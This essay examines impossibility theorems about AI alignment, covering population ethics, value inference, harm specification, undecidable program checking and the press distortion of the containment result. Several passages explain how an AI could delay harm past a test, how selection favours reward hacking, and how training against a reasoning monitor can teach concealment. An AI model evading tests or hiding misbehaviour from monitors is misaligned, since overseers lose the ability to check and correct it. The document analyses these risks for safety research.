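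### A theorem with four conditions

Arrhenius has turned this kind of argument into a series of theorems. The simplest one that Eckersley uses has four conditions:

- **Quality:** some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population in which everyone has very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance Addition:** raising the welfare of everyone in a population and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make it worse.
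- **Inequality Aversion:** take any group at a high level of welfare, and any two lower levels. If enough other people live at the lowest level, it is at least as good for everyone to live at the middle level instead.
- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is the better one.

No transitive ranking meets all four. The proof takes five steps:

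1. Start with the excellent population that Quality provides, and call it A.
2. Raise everyone's welfare slightly and add a vast number of people at welfare 1. By Dominance Addition, the result, A+, is not worse than A.
3. Move everyone in A+ to welfare 2. By Inequality Aversion, the result, Y, is at least as good as A+, provided that we added enough people.
4. Raise everyone to welfare 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, the result, Z, is better than Y.
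5. Welfare of 3 is still very low, so by Quality A is at least as good as Z. Since Z is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as A+, A must be better than A+. This contradicts step 2.

The impossibility result depends on all four conditions, because for each one there is a way of ranking populations that violates only that condition. Ranking by total welfare violates only Quality, and ranking by average welfare violates only Dominance Addition. Ranking by the welfare of the best-off member violates only Inequality Aversion, and treating all populations as equally good violates only Egalitarian Dominance. The result also depends on transitivity. If one population ranks above another only when Egalitarian Dominance requires it, and all other pairs count as equally good, the ranking meets all four conditions but isn't transitive.

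These theories are unattractive. Averaging, for example, implies that a population of millions in torment is better than one person in slightly worse torment. People who accept the Repugnant Conclusion can add up welfare, but Arrhenius (2011) points out in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* that they must then accept a worse conclusion, that any number of horrible lives, together with enough lives barely worth living, would be better than a population in which everyone flourishes.

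Inequality Aversion is probably the most doubtful of the four conditions. In step 3 it lets tiny gains for many people outweigh the loss of everything that made the best lives excellent. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, argues that the condition doesn't properly reflect egalitarian intuitions. Other theorems by Arrhenius replace it with a condition about slight losses, but they assume that a finite number of slight steps leads from an excellent life to a very poor one. Thomas argues we can't take this for granted. For instance, an extra day of mild pleasure might always improve a life slightly, even if no number of such days could make up for a lack of love or thought.

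Thomas is still somewhat pessimistic because theories that use this gap have trouble with risk. If excellent lives outweigh any number of drab ones, a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of creating them may have to outweigh a near-certain improvement to the drab world.

### From impossibility to uncertainty

Eckersley relies on theorems from population ethics rather than Arrow's theorem, and says that Arrow's constraints, such as the impossibility of comparing preferences between people, may not apply to AI systems. The population ethics theorems hold even if we know exactly how good everyone's life is. They also apply to goals learned from human feedback, if those goals form a complete ranking. Eckersley also thinks it would be irresponsible to build acceptance of something like the Repugnant Conclusion into a powerful system when people disagree so much.

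The proposal is to give such systems uncertain objectives. One version is a partial ordering, which can leave two outcomes unranked. In the proof above, a system might rank Z above Y and Y above A+, but leave A unranked against all three. Eckersley proves that at least two conditions must be relaxed in this way. If only one comparison in the cycle were left open, the others would settle it by transitivity, and the resulting ranking would be the reverse of what the relaxed condition requires.

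The other version gives each comparison a probability. Every complete and transitive ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 100%. Some condition therefore has at least a 25% chance of being broken. For a cycle of n steps, that minimum is 1/n.

A partial ordering still doesn't meet the four conditions, because the proof never assumes that every pair of populations can be compared. Quality requires the judgment that A is at least as good as Z, and a system that leaves the two unranked only avoids judging that Z is better. Leaving them unranked could still be an improvement for a powerful AI, because it would not replace a few excellent lives with millions of drab ones based on a formula.

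A system that can't rank some of its options still needs a rule for what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. According to Thomas, philosophers agree very little about what to do in such cases. If a system treats unranked options as interchangeable, it could swap Z for A and then A for A+, ending up with an option it ranks below Z. It could avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up, but that rule isn't part of the ordering.

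Philosophers also disagree about how much to leave unranked. Parfit considered a change in which the welfare of the best-off falls from 101 to 99 while everyone else's rises from 95 to 99. He suggested that the two outcomes are only imprecisely comparable, because the quality of the best lives conflicts with equality and total welfare. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, replies that the best things in life may improve for the people who gain, so different values need not conflict. He adds that even if one person's gain leaves the comparison open, enough people gaining should settle it.

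Most AI systems will never have to compare worlds like A and Z. The proof applies only to choices that affect how many people exist, so a system that schedules trains can be aligned without a view on the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley replies that the same tensions arise on a small scale. A system that allocates money and doctors' time in a health service has to trade off the length of lives, their quality, and fertility. That is true, and such a system will sometimes violate a principle people care about, as health services already do.

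### Behaviour fits any set of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an AI can't work out a person's values from behaviour alone, however much of it the AI sees. This is a problem for any developers who hope to avoid moral theory by using inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what people want from what they do.

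They describe a person by two things. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour itself is called a policy, π:

p(R) = π

An AI can observe the policy π, but it has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

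Suppose that someone always chooses cake over fruit. Here are three explanations:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Always picks cake | 0 | 0 |

A helpful AI should offer cake in the first case and fruit in the second, and could offer either in the third. Watching the person for longer doesn't reveal which case applies, because all three explanations predict the same choices. Asking doesn't settle it by itself either, because saying "I like cake" is also behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse planner would produce those words in someone who dislikes cake.

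People usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations, as with Arvan's honest and dishonest rules. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program as in Hasan's theorem, is not enough here. Any planner and reward function that together produce π are enough to reconstruct π, so they can't be much simpler than π. Explanations like those in the table come close to this minimum, since each adds only a line or two to a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also takes only a short instruction, so a person's true values and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

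These results assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly, which seems reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would find sensible is more complicated than the silly ones. It has to account for the strength of each bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

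Looking inside someone's head might help. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to call. She may want to win money and think the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that his hand is even better. These goals are exact opposites here. Her thought process would reveal which one she has, but only to someone who knew which parts of it represented the odds and which represented Bob's manner.

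Neither an AI nor a person can learn values from behaviour without making assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". We constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and we often agree, so we must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. They hope that a few of these, together with enough data, will let an AI infer the rest. For example, it could assume that people mostly mean what they say, and that a choice someone regrets is more likely to have been a mistake.

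An AI that tried to avoid such assumptions by giving equal probability to a reward function and its exact opposite would have no reason to prefer one action to another, because the expected reward of every action would be ½R − ½R = 0. Learning under uncertainty therefore depends on which explanations the AI considers likely at the start, and people disagree about those. For example, observers may differ on whether a gambler's losses are the price of a hobby or a sign of addiction. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

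### Does defining harm outside the system make it impossible to specify?

Avoiding harm is a more modest goal than satisfying all human values. But Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can completely specify even harm for a system if something outside the system defines it. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the system's specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain we are about O without the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is that

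I(O; I) < H(O).

Mutual information can't be greater than entropy, so Young only has to prove that the two can't be equal. They are equal when the specification fully determines O. In the proof sketch, Young argues that this can't happen because O is external to the system and so "contains information not present in I", but that is what the proof was meant to show.

The theorem is true but only repeats its premise if "external" means that some information about harm is missing from the specification, and it is false if "external" means that something outside the system decides what counts as harm. Suppose harm means breaking a speed limit, and a town sets the limit at 30 or 50 with equal probability. The town decides, so the standard is external to the car, and H(O) is 1 bit. Once the car has stored the limit, I(O; I) is also 1 bit.

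Young also argues from the ambiguity of words. The paper's "semantic entropy" measures how widely the meanings of a concept vary. If half of all people count emotional distress as harm and the other half don't, the semantic entropy of "harm" is 1 bit. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment when semantic entropy is above zero. Young supports this by arguing that the specification can't fully capture O if H(O) is positive, but the car is a counterexample to that too.

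Disagreement about what harm means is still a serious problem. Young describes a hospital system that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, and the instruction to minimise harm doesn't determine which to choose. But a specification could include the right answer if there is one, and if there isn't, there is no true classification for it to miss.

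*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more informative kind of theorem, a lower bound on how much information about the true reward function a safe substitute must contain. The bound depends on, among other things, how safe the result has to be and how reliably an agent can bring about each outcome. One of the theorem's explicit premises is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how bad one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. Human values don't fit this premise, since anyone who knows that losing an arm is bad can guess that losing a leg is bad too. Developers may therefore have much less to specify than the bound suggests.

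Harm can be defined precisely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) includes a definition under which an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient at 60 on a health scale, and another would have left them at 80. The first treatment caused harm if the default is 70, but not if it is 50. So a system can contain a complete definition of harm, but someone has to choose the default. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) adds that we need a way to combine harms to different people.

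A system can also act before it has a complete definition. If the speed limit could be 30 or 50, a self-driving car can drive at 30. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) allows developers to describe harm in ordinary language, and assigns probabilities to the possible interpretations of that description. An AI could then avoid anything harmful under a reasonably probable interpretation. This caution makes the AI less useful, and it only works if some option is safe under all of those interpretations, which may not be true in the hospital.

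Doctors have always worked without a complete definition of harm. Young accepts this but replies that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in every area of life, and don't naturally share human values. Those are good reasons to be careful, but they don't show that a complete definition is necessary. Young recommends developing systems that can operate safely without one.

### Asking people what to do

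An AI that is unsure what people want could ask them, but a system that aims to satisfy people's preferences won't necessarily leave decisions to them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such a system may expect to do better by taking control from a person who isn't fully rational, and that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination. Developers may therefore have to require deference as a separate rule. Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives, but offers no proof.

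Deferring to people also requires deciding whom to ask. A user, a company and a government may give different answers, and how the AI describes the options can influence all of them. A vote or a court would make the process fairer, but someone still has to decide who takes part. In population ethics that choice can determine the result, because the ten extra people in A+ have no say in whether they will exist. Eckersley notes that pooling the preferences of people alive today may already favour some moral theories over others, and could give the present generation dictatorial power over later ones.

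Defenders of the impossibility claim can reply that every alternative to a complete specification contains contested value judgements. Somebody has to choose which comparisons an incomplete ordering leaves open, which behaviour a learning system treats as a mistake, and whose answers count. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, since patients go untreated while a hospital's system waits for guidance.

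This argument is decisive against anyone who promises an AI free of value judgements, but much weaker against a developer who promises only an AI that people can accept and correct. For example, a hospital can publish its rule for when the system must ask a doctor, then change that rule after listening to complaints, without first deciding which theory of population ethics is true.

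## What limits remain when perfect guarantees are given up?

A developer who promises only that people can accept and correct an AI doesn't need a checker that is right about every program. A checker that sometimes declines to answer, looks only a limited way ahead, or is occasionally wrong might be enough. The strongest argument for pessimism is that even these weaker checkers have limits.

### Two rulebooks

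Pérez-Acle, in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them. Every verdict must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a procedure can check in finite time. The paper considers three rules:

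- **Safety:** the program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
- **Confidentiality:** the program publishes the same output whichever of two secrets it receives.
- **Response:** the program eventually answers every request.

For the safety rule, every unsafe program has a certificate showing that it is unsafe, but no rulebook can supply a certificate for every safe program. If a program performs the forbidden operation at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and check. A rulebook that certified every safe program would also certify every computation that runs forever, which no rulebook can do. A program could, for instance, go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. That program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which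 nobody had proved when the paper came out.

Neither rulebook can be complete for the other two rules. A program can leak a secret by publishing nothing. If it publishes a 0 for one secret and nothing for the other, an observer can't tell whether the missing 0 is merely late. Similarly, an unanswered request may still get an answer, and an answer to one request doesn't show whether the next will be answered.

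The general theorem is that evidence can confirm a rule about visible behaviour only when a finite record can show that the program has satisfied it, whatever the program does later. "Calls the audit system before its first write" is a rule of this kind, while rules of the form "never does X" or "always eventually does X" are not. Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules in the confirmable form where a guarantee matters. This is useful advice, but the rewritten rule may guarantee much less than people wanted, because a program can call the audit system and then do something terrible.

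Any rulebook that never permits an unsafe program also excludes some safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. This program searches for the rulebook's certificate that it is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Such a certificate would therefore be wrong. Since the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, the search never ends and the program is safe. Excluding this program loses nothing useful, because all it does is search. The theorem doesn't show how many useful programs a rulebook excludes, which is what matters to developers.

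### What a deadline changes

If the rules cover only the first T steps of a program, a gatekeeper can decide all three by running the program for T steps on each input that matters. Reading the code might seem quicker, but Pérez-Acle proves that it can't be quicker for every program. For any gatekeeper that always gives the right answer, there is a short program that works as follows:

1. It runs the gatekeeper on its own code.
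2. If the verdict is "permitted", it performs the forbidden operation.
3. If the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing.

If the verdict arrives early enough for the program to act within T steps, it is wrong. The gatekeeper must therefore spend about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor on a standard model of a computer. This is the diagonal argument from the halting problem with a time limit added.

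Pérez-Acle also tested eight gatekeepers against programs generated to defeat them. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was right at all eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The other seven were wrong at every limit. One ran the program for half the time, another searched the code for the forbidden operation, and a third flipped a coin.

Running a program for T steps is often feasible, but it becomes infeasible when T has to cover everything a large machine could ever do, which can take 2^m steps with m bits of memory. Even then, the theorem applies only to gatekeepers that must always give the right answer. A gatekeeper that may refuse doubtful programs can quickly reject any program that contains a copy of the gatekeeper.

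Pérez-Acle states exactly when this more modest kind of gatekeeping is possible. Let O be the programs that the gatekeeper must admit and P all the programs that it may admit. It needs a set A that includes all of O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when an algorithm can decide membership in some such set A. If the gatekeeper may keep programs waiting forever, it only needs an algorithm that eventually confirms every member of A and never confirms a non-member. The Linux operating system already uses a checker that always reaches a verdict to screen extensions to its core. It admits only extensions it can prove safe, and rejects some safe ones.

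How many safe systems a checker fails to approve depends on how crude it is. For small finite machines, a simple rule that admits only those containing no forbidden operation admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For a similar confidentiality rule, which bans publishing anything, the figure fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. More careful methods did better on a collection of 483,641 very short programs. They decided safety without error for 98.2% of the programs, but settled confidentiality for only 42.6% of the cases whose answer was known.

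### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to study how often undecidability causes trouble for programs that nobody designed to be difficult. There were 200,000 programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. Each program could do simple arithmetic on three stored numbers, jump to another instruction, publish a value or perform the forbidden operation. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not performed the forbidden operation by then.

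To measure the test's errors, Pérez-Acle needed to know which programs were really safe, so the analysis included only programs whose behaviour was settled for good, such as by stopping or returning to an earlier configuration. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. The table shows how many unsafe 24-instruction programs the test missed.

| Length of test | Unsafe programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
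| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

Across programs of all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer programs tended to misbehave later, so a test that works for short programs may be too brief for long ones. For example, an 8-step test was enough to catch every unsafe program with four instructions.

One error persisted. From 64 steps onwards, the test wrongly forbade between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept their secret, depending on program length. At 1,024 steps it wrongly forbade 5,433 programs. All of them published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

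Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". A brief test almost always correctly judges the safety of a random program, but it always fails against a program written to defeat it.

That is a fair description of these programs, but random strings of instructions are not typical software. They rarely count to a large number before acting, whereas people often write programs with long delays. A backup program might delete old files after 90 days, and a one-minute test would miss an innocent mistake in that step. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that a different selection of programs would give different rates, and that the simulations don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave.

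### Hard networks and hard transformers

A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes running, so the main obstacle to checking it may be the time the check takes rather than undecidability. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that checking simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no method can check these properties for every such network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

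A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that the inputs x, y and z are each 0 or 1. A ReLU can compute

max(0, 1 − x − y − z),

which is 0 if at least one input is 1, and 1 if none is. Adding up many such units, with some inputs reversed, gives the number of conditions in a logic puzzle that a proposed solution breaks. Checking that the total never reaches 0 therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution, and some puzzles of this kind appear to be extremely hard.

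Many networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues used their method to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each ReLU can be on or off, so there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, but a good method can rule out vast numbers of them at once. Agarwal, whose trilemma relies partly on this kind of hardness, describes two kinds of tool. Reluplex and Marabou give exact answers but can take exponential time, while α-β-CROWN runs in polynomial time but certifies properties only over limited regions of inputs. To apply either kind to a chatbot, someone would also have to state the property to check.

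Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved a stronger result about transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They studied a simplified version in which each position in a text draws on exactly one other position at a time. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. No fast general method exists, and unlike the ReLU result, this doesn't depend on P and NP being different.

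The reason is that small transformers of this kind can count to enormous numbers. A transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can count to 2^(2^N), and the shortest text it accepts may be about that long. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits. Real models have a maximum text length, which makes the problem easier. Running the model on a text shows whether it causes trouble, so finding such a text is an NP problem if the maximum length counts towards the problem's size. The EXPSPACE result therefore depends on text length being unlimited. Even with a maximum length, the problem can still be far too hard to solve in practice.

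Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites both hardness results and argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate because a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases. However, a guarantee about one system must cover the worst *input* it could receive, whereas the hardness theorems are about the worst *system* that a method of checking could face. A developer may be able to build a different system. Großmann accepts that these theorems don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

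### How much do people and AI have to tell each other?

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) looks for a limit that would remain even with unlimited computation. He models alignment as reaching agreement by exchanging messages. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, and they talk until the scores any two of them expect differ by at most ε on every objective. They may miss this target with a small probability δ.

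The agents in the basic model are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and exchange messages without errors. If alignment is hard for them, Nayebi argues, it can only be harder for real people and machines. The main lower bound is that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of reaching agreement needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M · N² · log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Greater precision raises the bound more slowly, since each halving of ε adds the same amount.

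With 10 agents, 100 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 66,000 bits if we ignore the unknown constant in front. That is roughly 8 kilobytes, less than a small photograph, so the formula doesn't by itself make alignment impractical. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable comes from cases in which M, the number of objectives, is astronomically large. This happens, for example, if every possible state of the world needs its own objective, since a situation described by 300 yes-or-no facts has 2^300 states.

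This depends on the objectives being largely unrelated. If all M objectives were the same, one conversation would settle them all, and the amount of communication needed would not grow with M. Human values are partly related, since someone who learns that a person hates being lied to about money can guess a good deal about how that person feels about other lies. The N² also depends on requiring every pair of agents to agree. People may not need two AI systems to agree with each other as long as each does what its users want.

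Nayebi proves a higher bound for a narrower class of methods, in which each bit of a message can shift the agents' beliefs by only a limited factor and the agents must first reconcile their starting beliefs in a particular way. This bound also grows with the number of states D and is proportional to M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs were.

The results for agents with limited computing power look much worse. For two agents with shared starting beliefs, one objective and a very generous tolerance, Nayebi calculates that one particular method will finish within about 10^(10^13) basic operations, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that this method, or a better one, needs that many.

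Agents that learn about each other's beliefs only by taking samples need at least on the order of 1/ν samples if their beliefs differ by ν. Nayebi constructs a case with D states in which ν is about e^−D, so 50 states require about 5 × 10^21 samples. An agent that could read the other's beliefs directly would only have to compare two lists of 50 numbers. As in Agarwal's statistical argument, much of the difficulty comes from black-box access.

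Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are many states. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a mistake in how people measure success. The proof shows that limited sampling can overlook rare states. Reward hacking follows only if those states also contain such mistakes and the system finds and exploits them. Nayebi advises agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating testing on the states where failure would be most dangerous, and describes the paper's outlook as "cautious optimism".

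### When something looks for the worst case

Defenders of the impossibility claims can reply that hard cases are no longer rare when someone is looking for them. An AI trying to get a harmful program past a test could delay the harm until the test was over, so the low error rates on random programs would be irrelevant.

Training can have a similar effect without the AI intending it. Suppose one model in 1,000 exploits a mistake in a test and scores higher than all the honest ones. A model picked at random is almost certainly honest, but if developers train 10,000 and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that it exploits the mistake is over 99.99%. Real training adjusts one model gradually instead of picking from thousands, but it also favours whatever raises the score. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a learned reward first improved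 performance by the intended standard and then made it worse.

This is the strongest of the defenders' replies, but it applies to some safeguards more than others. A sound checker remains sound however clever its opponent is, because the opponent can only cause it to reject more programs. A filter that only has a low average error rate lacks this protection. Developers can use sound checkers when they can state a rule precisely, such as a ban on writing to certain files, but for a rule like "don't help with serious crimes" they have to rely on judgement and statistics.

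Theorems also limit filters of that second kind. Großmann reports that Ball and colleagues (2026) constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This result rules out more than perfect filtering, so it still applies when people accept some mistakes. But it shows only that such models exist, not how closely the models people train resemble them.

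Training also doesn't favour every kind of fault. It reinforces an exploit if the exploit raises the score. A tendency to lie from 2030 onwards would not raise the score in 2026, so it would have to arise in some other way, perhaps as a side effect of something that does. Developers can also search for bad cases and correct the test when they find one. But Großmann warns that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide misbehaviour.

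### Small error rates and many uses

Großmann also argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough for a system that people use millions of times. If each use independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is one in a billion and people use the system a billion times a day. The chance of a catastrophe on the first day is then about 63%. To keep the chance below 1% over a year, p would have to be below about one in 36 trillion.

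Testing can't easily establish that a failure rate is very low. If testers run n independent tests that represent real use and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests, and the tests would be worth little if the system could recognise them.

These numbers are frightening partly because every failure in the example is a catastrophe. Most chatbot errors do limited harm, and people can correct them. Using several safeguards in a row can also help a great deal. A monitor that stops 99% of dangerous actions, whatever their cause, reduces the overall rate a hundredfold. The reduction is smaller if the monitor tends to miss the same actions that get past the first safeguard, which is likely if a capable system is looking for gaps in both.

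The uses may not be independent, because millions of copies of one model share the same weaknesses. For a given average failure rate, this makes it more likely that nothing goes wrong for a long time and then many copies fail together. A good record over the first billion uses would therefore be less reassuring than the formula implies.

### Is ordinary software a good guide?

People have known about undecidability for decades and still write useful, fairly reliable software. This is good evidence that theorems about all programs don't prevent progress on the programs people choose to write. Defenders of the impossibility claims can object that engineers wrote this software to be understood, its faults were accidents, and people could usually repair its failures. A trained model may have none of these advantages.

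Computer security is a closer comparison, because attackers do look for the worst case. People can manage hostile programs by restricting what the programs can do, but attackers keep finding ways in. Security engineers then fix the weakness, which helps only if the first successful attack isn't a disaster.

Experience with one AI may not even carry over to a group of them. Großmann describes a study by Shen and colleagues (2026) that compared single models with organisations of several models. All the models had been trained to follow written principles for Anthropic's Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that studies of this kind don't establish that the individual models were perfectly aligned to begin with.

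### What present safety arguments rest on

Developers of the most capable models publish safety arguments that combine test results, monitoring and judgements about what the models can do, without claiming to have proved the models safe. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

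An earlier report, from February 2026, argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. The claim did not cover more capable models, so Anthropic would need a new argument for those.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the February argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also gave the reviewers some unpublished material, but they judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. They were criticising the evidence, and the risk may have been as low as Anthropic said.

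No theorem prevents Anthropic from producing better evidence. But the argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm gets weaker as models become more capable, and the developer then needs evidence about the model's aims or the safeguards around it. In these cases, the model might look for gaps in a test, and low error rates from earlier, less capable models are least informative.

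## How did limited theorems become sweeping slogans?

Most people who hear that safe AI is mathematically impossible have read only a headline, a title, or a line in another paper that cites the proof, and these tend to omit the proof's conditions. The easiest case to follow is the argument from the halting problem that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

### From the theorem to the headline

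Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. In the 2021 version of their paper, they kept the 2016 title but added some cautions: many programs remain predictable despite the halting problem, the result rules out a single algorithm for "an arbitrary instance" of the containment problem, and approximate solutions with a small error rate remain possible. But they also strengthened a claim. In the 2016 abstract they called it "infeasible" to simulate a superintelligence, and in 2021 they called it "impossible".

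Two of the authors worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, omits the remark about errors. News reports followed within days, including Robitzki's *Scientists* on the website Futurism and Technology Decisions' *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021).

| Where | Wording | What the claim covers |
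|---|---|---|
| Theorem | "The harming problem is undecidable" | Predicting harm without error, for every program and input |
| Remark after the theorem | "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" | Predicting harm with some errors |
| Title of the paper | "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" | Containing a superintelligence |
| Max Planck Society | "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI" | Controlling it by any means |
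| Robitzki | "humanity will never be able to control" it | Controlling it by any means, ever |
| Technology Decisions | "would not be possible to control a super-intelligent AI" | Controlling it by any means |

The claim broadened most between the paper and the press release, before any journalist had reported it. One reason is that the press release replaced "contain" with "control", a much wider term. The paper reproduces the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of eight ways to control a superintelligence, such as limiting its hardware, giving it good goals, or setting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. The theorem is about a checker that predicts harm before a program runs, and that method is not on the list.

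The release keeps the phrase "no single algorithm" but applies it to determining "whether an AI would produce harm to the world". "An AI" could mean any AI or one in particular, and the theorem supports only the claim that no algorithm is right about every AI.

In the release, co-author Iyad Rahwan says that a containment algorithm could accidentally halt itself. People would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, so the algorithm would be unusable. In the paper's model, however, the AI cannot start until the algorithm has cleared it. If no answer came, people could leave the AI switched off, which would put nobody in danger but might mean losing the use of a harmless AI.

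Robitzki gives a different reason, that the containment algorithm would have to be at least as powerful as the AI. The proof doesn't depend on power, since even a checker with far more computing power than HaltHarm would fail on some inputs. Robitzki also suggests that containment would take technology far more advanced than today's, perhaps because the release mentions "our current paradigm of computing", but faster computers will not make an undecidable problem decidable.

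Other outlets varied the wording. ProcessOnline used one of the blunter headlines, *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021). IMDEA Networks, a research institute where another of the authors worked, ran the same text under a milder one, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*. The story also reached an OECD database of AI incidents and hazards, as *Scientists Warn of Uncontrollable Superintelligent AI Risk* (2021). The AI-generated summary there uses the phrase "may be fundamentally impossible", which is more cautious than the press release, but it attributes the warning to "multiple studies".

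### A missing sentence about Arrow's theorem

Researchers also drop qualifications when they quote each other. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collects results from 13 fields, from control theory to astronomy, as evidence that people can't fully control advanced AI. One quotation comes from a passage where Eckersley introduces Arrow's theorem and then adds that it results from constraints that "may not apply to AI systems". Yampolskiy replaces that qualification with an ellipsis and continues with Eckersley's next sentence, about other impossibility results. A reader would think Eckersley considered Arrow's theorem an obstacle to alignment, when Eckersley had just set it aside.

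Yampolskiy admits he was "forced to cherry-pick quotes" and encourages readers to consult the originals. The missing sentence also contains a mistake, because Arrow's proof doesn't need one of its two constraints, incentive compatibility, which means that people can't gain by misreporting their preferences. But the omission still matters because the other constraint, that preferences can't be compared between people, is a real premise that AI developers might be able to drop.

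In their later survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy repeat the sentence about Arrow almost word for word, without quotation marks and again without the qualification. Großmann then cites Eckersley for using "social-choice impossibility results". Social choice is the field of Arrow's theorem, so readers could easily miss that Eckersley's argument rests on population ethics. The description is still defensible, since ranking populations is a kind of social choice.

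### Before a run or during it?

Großmann also cites the containment theorem as evidence that monitoring can't reliably detect harm. Großmann credits Alfonseca and colleagues with showing that it is undecidable "at runtime" whether an action will cause harm, but they did not show this. Their Control function judges a whole run before it begins, whereas a runtime monitor, like the guard that stops HaltHarm, only has to judge the next step. The citation would be right if the next step were to start another program, as AI agents that write software often do.

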